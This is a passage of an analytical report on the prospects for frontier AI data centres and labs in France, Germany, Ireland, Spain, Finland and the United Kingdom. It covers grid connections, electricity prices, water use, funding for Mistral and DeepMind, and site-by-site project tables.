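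The first phase comes to about $17bn a gigawatt, a little over half of what Epoch AI's cost model implies for a full campus, perhaps because SoftBank expects tenants to supply many of the chips. webhosting.today's *SoftBank pledged €75 billion to build AI data centers in France* (2026) casts doubt on SoftBank's ability to fund even its own share, and reports that the company had recently scaled back a financing arrangement.

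The contracts are at an early stage too. EDF has named SoftBank its preferred bidder for a 400 MW data centre at Bouchain, one of EDF's former power-station sites. The two will sign a final lease only after SoftBank has its permits. On 10 November SoftBank won fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project, according to Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). The project is presumably the one at Dunkirk, since the other two sites are smaller.

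The plan most closely tied to a French lab is a campus at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. Its backers are the Emirati investment fund MGX, France's state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, puts the cost at €50bn and the first phase in 2028. The regional environmental authority estimated that the 11 buildings would draw about 850 MW. The backers originally announced 1.4 GW, and opponents still use that figure in the GreenVoice petition *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*. At either size, €50bn should be enough to pay for the chips as well as the buildings.

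The money would transform Fouju, whose annual budget is €650,000. The mayor supports the project, but local environmentalists object to the 613 backup generators and to possible chemical leaks from 680 cooling units. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May. Some Canadian developers have met stronger opposition, but the campus still had to get through its public consultation.

Google's plans near Châteauroux are less definite. The company intends to buy 79 hectares for a data centre of up to 500 MW, which would be the first it owns in France, and has signed a memorandum with the energy company Engie about supplying it. The 1.2-gigawatt site would be a second one nearby. A local mayor told Mediapart that Google had paused plans for the second site, and Google says it has made no final decision on either.

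Two smaller projects may arrive sooner. Data4, a data-centre operator, has confirmed a €5bn campus at Escaudain in the north that will eventually have 700 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, plans to open a site at Béthune at the end of 2026 and spend €8bn there in total. At Epoch AI's average cost, €8bn would buy about 240 MW of IT power.

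| Site | Developer or backers | Power | Latest known stage | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Béthune | Nebius | about 240 MW (estimate) | Preparing to open | End of 2026 |
| Fouju | MGX, state bank, Mistral, Nvidia | 850 MW to 1.4 GW | Public consultation | 2028 |
| Bosquel | SoftBank, Sesterce | 1 GW | Developer selected | By 2031 |
| Dunkirk | SoftBank | about 1.7 GW | Announced | By 2031 |
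| Bouchain | SoftBank | 400 MW | Preferred bidder, no final lease | By 2031 |
| Escaudain | Data4 | 700 MW | Launch confirmed | No firm date |
| Châteauroux, first site | Google | up to 500 MW | Land purchase planned | No decision |
| Châteauroux, second site | Google | 1.2 GW | Grid application, then paused | 2033 or later |

French companies account for only 9 percent of the power that developers have reserved, according to the Shift Project. France is therefore much more likely to house foreign labs than to supply a domestic one. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, which makes OpenAI a plausible tenant in the north. A French consortium, AION, has also bid for an EU gigafactory, but at 200 MW it would be small compared with these plans.

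### Mistral's money and computers

Mistral has raised more than any other European AI company but very little by American standards. In September 2026 it closed a €3bn round that valued it at more than €21bn, nearly double its valuation a year earlier. Samsung Electronics led the round. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had led the previous round. The other shareholders include France's state investment bank, Nvidia and several American venture-capital firms.

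The new funding is about $3.5bn at $1.15 to the euro. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about a month. Mistral's valuation, around $24bn, is less than the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

Mistral's revenue has grown quickly from a small base. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, put annualised revenue above $400m in February 2026 and expected it to pass €1bn by the end of the year. Anthropic took in more than €1bn a week in the third quarter. Mistral began the year with several hundred employees, which is a reasonable size for a research team but leaves fewer people to sell and install its products.

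Mistral is now building its own computing capacity. In March it borrowed $830m to buy 13,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). They are for a data centre of about 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. If each is about as powerful as a GB200, together they equal roughly 35,000 H100s, less than half of what the world's largest site had in August 2024. Colossus 2 has about 43 times as much computing power as Mistral's site, which is a gap of about three years at the rate the largest sites have been growing.

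Mistral has also promised €1.2bn for a site in Sweden, due to open in 2027, and wants 200 MW across Europe by the end of that year. At Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt, 200 MW would cost about $7.6bn, more than twice what Mistral raised in September, so it will have to borrow most of the money or rent most of the capacity. It would then have about a sixth of the computing power that Colossus 2 has today. A large share of the Fouju campus would give it more, but being one of the four backers does not give Mistral the money to fill the campus with chips.

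### How far behind its models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Mistral's Large 3 model, at its release in December 2025, scored a little over half as much on that index as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which then led. American labs had passed Large 3's score by the end of 2024, so Mistral was at least 12 months behind. Some of the gap arose because Large 3 answered without reasoning first, while the leading models reasoned at length.

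Mistral has since released Medium 3.5, but the American labs have also released several new models, so Mistral probably still trails them by about a year. That gap is much smaller than the gap in computing power, which reflects well on the team. Mensch came from DeepMind and his two co-founders from Meta, so they already knew how to train large models. Mistral can also learn from what other labs publish, which costs less than making the discoveries itself. But with fewer chips it can test fewer ideas, so it would struggle to overtake labs that run many more experiments.

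### Mistral's answer and its critics

In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral argues that its customers no longer care mainly about who has the most powerful model, and that businesses and governments now want to use AI without giving up control of their data or infrastructure. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own machines. It also sells computing capacity and finished products, and says more than 125 large companies use them, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

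The June order is the best argument for downloadable weights. Washington could tell Anthropic to switch off its newest models, but nobody can recall weights that a customer has already downloaded. Yet Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and if Mistral was a year behind, some of them were probably better than anything Mistral had. A European company that lost Fable 5 for 18 days had little reason to switch to Mistral unless it feared a broader order next time.

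Mistral also claims to be the only company that offers open models, the computers to run them and the products built on them. Google does much the same with its Gemma models and its cloud, though it keeps its best models closed. Chinese developers also give away strong models, which a European bank can run on its own servers without sending data to China. This weakens Mistral's advantage with customers who care about control but not about where a model was made.

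Leicht doubts that allied countries should pay to build their own models, which he describes as a costly form of insurance. He would rather they hosted American labs. He argues that computing capacity is worth much more when it runs frontier models than when it trains "the sixth-best open source model east of Lisbon", and that no global market would be affected if the French government switched off its own data centres. He underrates Mistral as a business, since Airbus and HSBC have reasons beyond patriotism to buy its models. His argument is stronger against spending public money on a race to the frontier.

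France's experience so far suggests that spare power and a good team are not enough to host a frontier AI lab. Fluidstack had a site, the government's backing and the promise of a gigawatt, but it left for bigger contracts in the United States. Mistral has the team and could use the power, but the owner of a one-gigawatt campus must spend $4bn to $7bn in an average year to replace ageing chips. That is several times the revenue Mistral expected for 2026 and more than its largest funding round so far. Mistral would need either much faster growth or investors willing to cover losses as large as those of American labs for years.

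## Power and water in Germany, Ireland, Spain and Finland

France has spare nuclear power and prepared sites. Other EU countries follow the same EU rules but have very different grids. Where waits are longest, a grid connection takes seven to ten years, according to Agora Energiewende's *Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (2026), and Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt already limit new data centres. Germany has the most data-centre capacity in the EU, while data centres in Ireland use an unusually large share of the country's electricity. Spain has cheap solar power but little water to spare, and Finland has cold air and, on windy days, more electricity than it needs.

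### Why Frankfurt is full

German data centres had 2,980 MW of IT power in 2025, of which about 500 MW served AI and scientific supercomputing, according to the federal government's data-centre strategy (*Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, 2026). More than a third of the total is around Frankfurt. Operators first went there to be near the banks and DE-CIX, an exchange where internet networks pass traffic to one another, but a lab training a model doesn't need to be near either.

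The city's grid depends on upstream lines owned by TenneT, a transmission company whose upgrades are well behind schedule. The local grid operator has rationed power since 2021, according to *Strombedarf von Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, a presentation by one of its managers (Katzenmeyer, 2025). It divides the available capacity among large applicants in proportion to what they request. If 50 MW is free and companies request 500 MW in total, one that asks for 100 MW gets 10 MW. This gives applicants a reason to request more than they need. The rule first applied to requests of 10 MW or more, but the operator lowered the threshold to 3.5 MW in 2025. Heat pumps and electric cars take priority until the grid is larger.

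The operator plans about ten new substations and expects to add 1,000 MW by 2037, roughly doubling the grid's capacity. A one-gigawatt campus would use all of the added capacity. The German internet industry association eco estimates that the wait for a grid connection is up to seven years nationally and over ten in Frankfurt.

### The queue in the rest of Germany

A very large site can avoid a city's grid by connecting directly to Germany's national transmission network, which four companies run. Applications to them from large users and storage projects rose from 15 GW at the end of 2022 to 220 GW three years later, according to a presentation from 50Hertz, one of the four (Jahns, 2026). Much of this came from companies that want to build giant batteries. The operators used to handle requests in order of arrival, so a speculative battery project could delay a data centre that was ready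 to build.

Since April 2026 the operators have ranked projects by readiness. A developer pays €50,000 to apply, according to *Powering the AI boom* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The operators then score the project's land rights, permits, technical design, finances and benefit to the grid. To accept an offer, the developer pays a deposit of €1,500 per megawatt. That is €1.5m for a gigawatt, too little to deter speculators from reserving power for a $32bn campus. Connection agreements may be a stronger deterrent, because they typically set a date for starting operation and let the grid operator withdraw if the developer is at fault for missing it.

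On 1 December the operators announced the results of the first round. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections* (2026) reports that 346 projects applied for 156 GW and 54 received offers. Batteries got 12.4 GW and data centres 5.6 GW. There were twelve data centres, according to *54 neue Netzanschlüsse im ersten Reifegradverfahren der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber vergeben* (2026), so their average offer was about 470 MW. The operators had already granted data centres 4.5 GW under the old system, which brings the total to about 10 GW, more than three times the IT power of all German data centres in 2025.

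The power will take years to arrive. Orrön Energy, a Swedish renewables company, received grid connection offers for 4 GW of data centres and batteries in Germany, with connections from 2030 (Dobler, 2026, *Orrön Energy erhält Netzanschlussangebote für 4 Gigawatt Rechenzentren und Batteriespeicher in Deutschland*). The rules may also change again. In August the German government introduced a bill to reform grid connections (Bundesregierung, 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts*). Freshfields warns that the draft has no transitional provisions for applications already under way.

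Many developers are now considering Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, where the local grid operator has received 170 data-centre enquiries totalling 22 GW, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Data centres Germany planning own fossil fuel plants citing slow grid connections*. The Schwarz Group, the retailer backing Cohere, expects to open a large data centre in Lübbenau, Brandenburg, at the end of 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen*, 2026). But Brandenburg also has a queue for grid connections, and in August a billion-euro AI project at Frankfurt (Oder), on the Polish border, was still waiting for one, according to MOZ's *Rechenzentrum in Frankfurt (Oder)*.

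The government also recommends the Rhineland's lignite district, where coal power stations already have strong transmission lines. Hamburg is a poor alternative for now because its grid operator awarded no new capacity in its first allocation round (Jendrischik, 2026, *Hamburg stoppt neue Großanschlüsse ans Stromnetz*). Some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

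Others plan their own gas plants. The American operator CyrusOne wants to add a 61 MW plant to its Frankfurt site in 2029, but a one-gigawatt campus would need more than 16 times as much power. From January 2027, German law will also require data centres to match all their electricity use with renewable power, at least on an accounting basis, which makes a large gas plant harder to justify.

A one-gigawatt campus in Brandenburg or the Rhineland is feasible, probably between 2031 and 2033. It would cost more than this year's investment in all German data centres, which *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, puts at a record €23.5bn (about $27bn). The campus would have 833 MW for computers, more than the 670 MW that BÖRSE ONLINE, citing Bitkom, gives for AI and supercomputing in the whole country.

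### European and American electricity prices

The German strategy acknowledges that the country's electricity prices are in the upper third internationally. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That comparison is somewhat misleading for a gigawatt campus, which would buy in bulk and avoid local distribution costs.

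The table gives rough estimates of what such a campus would pay. The European prices are average wholesale prices in 2025 plus approximate grid fees and taxes. The American price is the average for industrial customers.

| Country | Price per kWh (US cents) | Yearly bill for 6.1 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | about 15 | $915m |
| Spain | about 10 | $610m |
| United States | about 8.5 | $520m |
| Finland | about 8 | $490m |

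Germany taxes electricity at about two euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Factories pay almost none of this, but data centres pay in full, so the tax would cost the campus around €125m a year. Bitkom wants a lower tax or a subsidised industrial price for data centres. The government is asking Brussels to let it refund part of the carbon cost in data centres' power bills.

Even without such help, the German campus would cost only about $400m a year more than an American one, at most a tenth of what its owner would spend on replacing chips. The slow grid is a much better reason to avoid Germany than the extra cost.

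### Ireland's halt and its new rules

Data centres used 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the national statistics office, the CSO. Urban households used 18 percent. The data centres consumed 7,663 gigawatt-hours, an average draw of about 875 MW.

Most of the sites are around Dublin, where American technology companies have built for years and the grid has run short of capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said it was not imposing a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* argues that the strict criteria amounted to one. Companies with existing contracts could still expand, so consumption kept growing, including by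 10 percent in 2025.

New rules replaced the 2021 direction in December 2025 and apply to all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the criteria for sites above 10 MVA, roughly 10 MW. The developer must provide new generation on or near the site that can run on demand, as well as new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the site's yearly consumption. Grid operators also consider location, which counts against Dublin.

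For a one-gigawatt campus, 80 percent of consumption is 4.9 TWh a year. Ireland's onshore wind farms average about 28 percent of their maximum output, so the developer would need around 2 GW of new turbines, about two-fifths of the country's current total. The developer would also need up to 1 GW of gas plant or batteries. The government wants to place energy-intensive industry beside renewable supply and is preparing a law on private power lines, according to Mondaq. That could help a campus near a group of wind farms.

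Size is a further problem, because Ireland's record peak demand is only about six gigawatts. The campus would use almost as much electricity as four-fifths of the country's present data centres, and would raise data centres' share of national consumption to about 35 percent. The regulator, CRU, cites a forecast by the grid operator EirGrid that data centres with existing contracts will add 5.2 TWh a year between 2025 and 2034. The campus alone would add more than that. EirGrid's forecast for 2025 was well above the consumption that CSO measured, so the growth may be slower. A single gigawatt site in Ireland is therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s, though a lab could rent smaller amounts of capacity there much sooner.

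### Solar power and water in Spain

Spain has so many solar panels that the wholesale price of electricity often falls to zero or below on bright spring afternoons. A data centre runs at night too, when its owner has to buy wind, hydro, nuclear or gas power at higher prices. About 3 GW of panels could generate the 6.1 TWh a campus uses in a year, but only in daylight, and storing some of it would mean paying for batteries. Since a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the grid operator has kept more gas plants running to steady the voltage, and customers pay for them.

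Spain had roughly 400 MW of data centres in 2025, while developers held rights to connect more than 10 GW. Some of the reserved capacity may go unused for years. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays* describes companies in Spain reserving grid capacity several years ahead without enforced construction deadlines. It also reports that Amazon has waited up to seven years for grid connections in Europe.

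Aragon, a dry region in north-east Spain, has attracted the largest projects because it has plenty of wind, sun and land. Amazon opened data centres at Huesca, Villanueva de Gállego and El Burgo de Ebro in 2022, and announced a €15.7bn expansion in 2024. Microsoft and the investment firm Blackstone plan sites there too. Amazon's new data centres alone would use more electricity than the around 10 TWh a year that all of Aragon uses now.

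The dispute is mostly about water. In April 2025 the Guardian and the investigative journalism group SourceMaterial reported that Amazon's new Aragon sites had licences for an estimated 755,720 cubic metres a year. Meta has planned to use about 665,000 cubic metres at Talavera de la Reina, in central Spain. The table compares these volumes with household use, at 150 litres per person per day, and with the water needed to grow maize in the Ebro valley, at about 6,500 cubic metres per hectare.

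| Site | Water per year (million litres) | Household use of | Irrigated maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's new Aragon sites, licensed | 756 | 13,800 people | 116 hectares |
| Meta, Talavera de la Reina, planned | 665 | 12,100 people | 102 hectares |
| One-gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation | 7,700 | 140,000 people | 1,180 hectares |

Aragon's farmers irrigate roughly 400,000 hectares, so Amazon's licences allow it a tiny fraction of the water they use. The licensed volume is also small for the electricity involved, at less than 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour if the new sites used 10 TWh a year. Amazon could stay within that limit only by cooling with outside air most of the time and evaporating water on the hottest days.

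Farmers and towns also need water most on those days. In December 2024 Amazon asked for permission to use 48 percent more water at its three existing sites, citing rising temperatures and more frequent heatwaves. Campaigners from Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud is drying my river") object that Aragon already suffers from drought and that the licences don't count the water used to generate the sites' electricity. That amount would be small if the electricity came from wind and solar.

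Amazon answers that by 2030 it will return more water to communities than its data centres use, partly by paying for projects that reduce leaks and improve irrigation. Meta has a similar target. These projects are useful, but water saved in another river basin, or in winter, doesn't help a town that runs short in August.

A company could avoid most of the dispute over water by using dry cooling. A one-gigawatt campus in Aragon looks feasible around 2030 or 2031 for a developer that already has connection rights. A newcomer would probably have to buy them from an existing holder.

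### Gaps in Europe's water and energy data

EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy and water use every year, which should make companies' claims about water easier to check. But only about a third of the expected sites reported in the first round, which covered 2023. Those sites had an average PUE of about 1.36 and took in about 0.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour their computers used. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would take in around 1.6 billion litres a year, a fifth of what full evaporative cooling would consume.

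Those averages may look better than the true ones if better-run sites were more likely to report. The scheme also counts the water a site takes in without showing how much evaporates, and it leaves out water used at power stations. Most importantly, authorities keep the figures for individual sites confidential, so a resident of Huesca can look up a European average but not what a nearby data centre uses in July.

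Most German data centres appear to need little water. According to BÖRSE ONLINE, 65 percent use no more than 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and only about a third use evaporative cooling. The German government wants the European Commission's planned efficiency package to include a common rating and minimum standards for data centres, and to take water into account. A public rating for each site would be an improvement on confidential reports.

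### Finland's wind, cold and spare heat

Finland avoids most of these problems. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it near the top of their ten countries for the value of a new data centre, citing its cheap power and cool climate. Dry cooling can be used there almost all year with little extra electricity. At Hamina, on the south coast, Google cools its data centre with seawater drawn through the tunnel of a former paper mill.

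Wind farms now supply around a quarter of Finland's electricity. When the wind is strong, they and the nuclear plants can produce more than the country needs, and the price regularly drops below zero. In still, very cold weather, wind output falls sharply while demand approaches its record of about 15 GW. In January 2024, the price briefly reached almost €1.90 per kilowatt-hour in these conditions. A campus that could pause some of its training for a few hours at such times would save money and help the grid.

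Permits are less of an obstacle in Finland than in Germany. A developer can pursue the land-use plan, the environmental permit for its backup generators and the grid agreement at the same time, so the total wait is only as long as the slowest of the three. Since January 2026 a single national agency has handled environmental permits that used to go through several regional offices.

A Finnish site may also be able to sell its waste heat. Many towns have district heating, which warms buildings with hot water from a shared network. Water leaves the servers lukewarm, and large heat pumps raise its temperature enough for the network. Microsoft and the energy company Fortum plan to supply about 40 percent of the district heating in Espoo and two neighbouring towns this way. But a one-gigawatt campus would give off about 6 TWh of heat a year, about as much as Helsinki's whole network delivers.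 People also need very little heating in summer, so most of the campus's heat would go into the air.

The main limit is transmission. Most wind farms are in the west and north, while Helsinki and many data centres are in the south. Fingrid, the national grid operator, is building more lines between them and encourages large new users to build near the wind farms on the west coast. A lab could easily train models there, but it would be too far from the largest cities to sell them heat.

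Finland's existing data centres total roughly 300 MW. The grid operator, Fingrid, has enquiries for tens of gigawatts from data centres, hydrogen plants and other large users, but most of these projects will not be built. The cloud company Nebius has a 75 MW site at Mäntsälä and has announced a 310 MW one at Lappeenranta, near the Russian border. No data centre site in Finland has reached a gigawatt, but a developer that chose the west coast and signed a grid agreement in 2027 could plausibly have one that size running in 2030 or 2031.

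A tax change and the border with Russia could deter a lab from building in Finland. In 2025 the government decided to end data centres' reduced electricity tax, which would cost a one-gigawatt campus around €135m a year (already included in the price table). The border is 1,300 kilometres long, and an American official worried about sabotage would consider it a bigger problem than the cost of electricity.

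## The United Kingdom

Britain already has a large part of a frontier lab's research staff, and no EU country does. Google DeepMind, one of the five largest labs, started in London in 2010 and is still headquartered there. Britain is much weaker on electricity, which costs more than in Germany, and a site near London may have to wait until the 2030s for a connection. Researchers in London therefore help build Google's Gemini models on computers that are mostly in other countries.

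### Google DeepMind in London

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but co-founder Demis Hassabis resisted moving it to America. Many credit him with London's thriving AI scene, according to a Financial Times article cited in the newsletter *The new Square Mile*.

Outsiders can only estimate how many people work at DeepMind. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* puts the worldwide staff at about 4,000 in March 2026, twice as many as in 2023. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, cites estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 for Britain. DeepMind's British accounts give no headcount, because other Alphabet companies formally employ the staff. The accounts do show staff costs of £1.01bn for 2024 (about $1.35bn at $1.34 to the pound), which is less than Anthropic's current staff costs for a single quarter.

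In 2023 Google merged London-based DeepMind with its Californian lab, Google Brain, and researchers on both continents built Gemini together. Google does not say how much of the work came from London. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the arrangement complicated decisions and frustrated researchers on both sides.

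This year Google moved the leadership of Gemini to its headquarters in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-time DeepMind leader, moved there and now runs Google's AI research and operations. Hassabis is staying in London as chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, but he has given up daily management. The head of an important coding project also left Britain for California.

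DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Britain had no say in the matter. Since 2022, British ministers have been able to block foreign takeovers of AI companies, but Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014.

### What Britain has gained

The clearest benefit is tax revenue. Income tax and national insurance take about half of what an employer spends on people paid this much, so DeepMind's payroll could have brought the Treasury up to £500m in 2024. The figure may be lower if the payroll included staff abroad.

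DeepMind's researchers also start new companies. David Silver, one of its best known, left this year to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1bn in seed capital. That is a very large sum for a new company, but at Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt it would buy only 29 MW of IT power.

Hosting DeepMind has not given Britain a special right to use American models. When the June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the British government spent days lobbying for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). US officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to every country, and the one that came two weeks later did. The order did not affect Google, but a similar one for Gemini could have shut DeepMind's British employees out of a model they had helped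 to build.

The government also wants its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, to test new models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had dropped its objection by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Washington reversed both restrictions within weeks, but having DeepMind in London made no visible difference to either decision.

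### OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's offer

London's researchers have also attracted DeepMind's American rivals. In April Anthropic, which had just over 200 employees in the city, announced a new office for up to 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. OpenAI has taken space in King's Cross for more than 500 people (Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to 158,000 square feet* (2026)). Many of the staff will sell or support products, and some of the researchers will come from DeepMind, so the country will gain fewer new researchers than the office plans suggest. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, says the boom is also squeezing local start-ups.

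The British government hoped Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would lead the company to expand in Britain. Its proposals ranged from a larger London office to a dual stock listing, with shares trading in London as well as New York, according to Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026). The prime minister's office supported the proposals, and officials planned to present them to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May (City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*).

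Anthropic announced the larger office less than two weeks after the proposals became public. Companies usually negotiate leases of that size for months, so the proposals probably had little to do with the expansion. Unlike Austria's letter, the British proposals did not ask Anthropic to establish itself abroad, which made them easier for the US government to tolerate. They would also have given Britain less, since a dual listing makes it easier for British funds to buy shares but gives the government no control over the company.

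### Power prices in Scotland and the south

The electricity price for a one-gigawatt campus in Britain would be roughly 16 pence (21 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, estimated on the same basis as the German and Spanish prices in the previous section. The yearly bill would be about $1.3bn, two and a half times the bill for the same campus in America. Gas plants set the wholesale price most of the time, and levies that support wind and solar farms add several pence. Some heavy industries get relief from those levies, but data centres generally do not.

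Britain has a single wholesale electricity price. Scotland's wind farms often produce more than Scotland needs, and the lines to England cannot carry all of the surplus. The grid operator then pays Scottish wind farms to stop and gas plants further south to start, and consumers cover the cost. A data centre beside an idle wind farm still pays the national price for energy. The government considered regional prices but rejected them in 2025.

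It plans to offer discounts in some AI Growth Zones instead. These are areas where the government gives data centres help with planning and power. As CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains, a data centre in the right place reduces the payments for switching plants off and on, and the discount is meant to match that saving up to a regional limit. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the limits for a 500 MW site. Applied to a one-gigawatt campus, they would have these effects:

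| Location | Maximum discount per MWh | Saving per year | Price per kWh (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | £24 | £147m | about 18 |
| Cumbria | £16 | £98m | about 19 |
| North-east England | £14 | £86m | about 20 |
| Southern England | none | none | about 21 |

Even the Scottish price would be higher than Germany's, and the yearly bill would be about $600m above the American one. A lab could afford that, but the discount is uncertain. According to Mondaq, it should start in April 2027 if the legislation is ready, and the government will review it in 2030. A developer that starts planning a campus now might not finish it until after the review.

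### The queue and the growth zones

Early in 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted around 140 proposed data centres that would together need about 50 GW, more than Britain's peak demand. Many will never be built, but they can delay the others. The grid operator has begun to favour projects that are ready over those that applied first, although it concentrated on power stations and batteries. According to PublicTechnology (2025), the government promised a plan in the 2025 budget to remove speculative data centres from the queue as well and let only the "most strategic and credible" go ahead.

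The UK government says in a policy paper that slow planning decisions and delays in getting power are the biggest barriers to AI data centres. In the growth zones, officials want to give priority projects the capacity that others release and reserve capacity at particular points on the grid. They are also looking for a way to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations. The government estimates that a 500 MW site could connect five years sooner as a result (Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027*).

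Reserving grid capacity helps the chosen projects by making others wait, but it adds no new capacity. Private lines would add some, but a developer would still need land rights, scarce transformers and a substation that can supply the power. The reforms should therefore help a few large sites much more than Britain's data centres as a whole.

Growth zones also come with planning reforms in England, an office that deals with developers on the government's behalf, and an initial £5m per site for local communities, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

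### The sites so far

Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, planned what would have been Britain's largest AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as its main customer. It was to contain 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). That is about a seventeenth of the number in a one-gigawatt campus. The computers would need about 48 MW at roughly the power Epoch AI assumes for the slightly older GB200.

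Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's Loughton site in October after learning that it might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s (Slashdot, *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up*, 2026). Nscale says it remains committed to the £2bn project (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). The company is in less trouble than the site. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Nscale is negotiating another large computing contract. Loughton could supply only a small part of a deal that size, and Nscale also develops sites in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

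In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, with up to 8,000 accelerators at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI paused the project the following spring. By July it had neither confirmed funding nor a grid connection, and OpenAI had not visited the site, according to Дорошенко's *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*. The $26bn of investment advertised by the government was a theoretical estimate of the equipment's cost.

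| Site | Developer | Promised power | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsham, Lincolnshire | Greystoke | about 1 GW | Planning application made in 2025 |
| Ravenscraig, Lanarkshire | Apatura | 550 MW | Preparing a planning application in 2025 |
| Culham, Oxfordshire | Government-owned site | 100 MW, later 500 MW | First growth zone, named in 2025 |
| Stargate UK, north-east England | OpenAI, Nvidia, Nscale | about 65 MW (estimate) | Paused |
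| Loughton, Essex | Nscale | about 48 MW (estimate) | Main customer gone, power delayed |

Ravenscraig, a former steelworks, is the most promising of these because it is on the Scottish side of the crowded lines. Apatura's £3.9bn budget (Scottish Construction Now, *Scotland’s AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans*) comes to about $9.5bn a gigawatt. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for buildings and utility works alone, so a tenant would have to supply the chips. Elsewhere in the county, the Lanarkshire growth zone has attracted £300m of new investment (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). That would pay for about 11 MW of fully equipped computing.

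The promised jobs deserve some scepticism. Apatura expects its site to support 2,837 jobs a year once it opens, or about five per megawatt, while Meta expects to employ 300 people at a site in Alberta nearly twice as large. Apatura's figure may include jobs at suppliers and in local shops. CITP, a British centre for research on trade policy, cites American data-centre deals in which at least $811m of tax relief supported an estimated 837 permanent jobs, or nearly $1m per job.

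The government nevertheless wants far more sites. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest, and warns against relying "almost entirely" on other countries. Six one-gigawatt campuses would cost about $190bn and use more than a tenth of Britain's electricity. In November the growth minister said construction would continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). But a developer in Essex may have to wait until the mid-2030s for about 50 MW, so the 2030 target looks unachievable. A single one-gigawatt site in Scotland or northern England is plausible in the early 2030s if the growth-zone reforms work.

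### Water in the south-east

Water is also scarce in southern England. In 2021 the Environment Agency, which regulates water use in England, classified the areas served by Thames Water, Affinity Water and most other suppliers in the south-east as seriously water-stressed. In 2025 it projected that England's public supply would be five billion litres a day short by 2055 unless companies and households acted.

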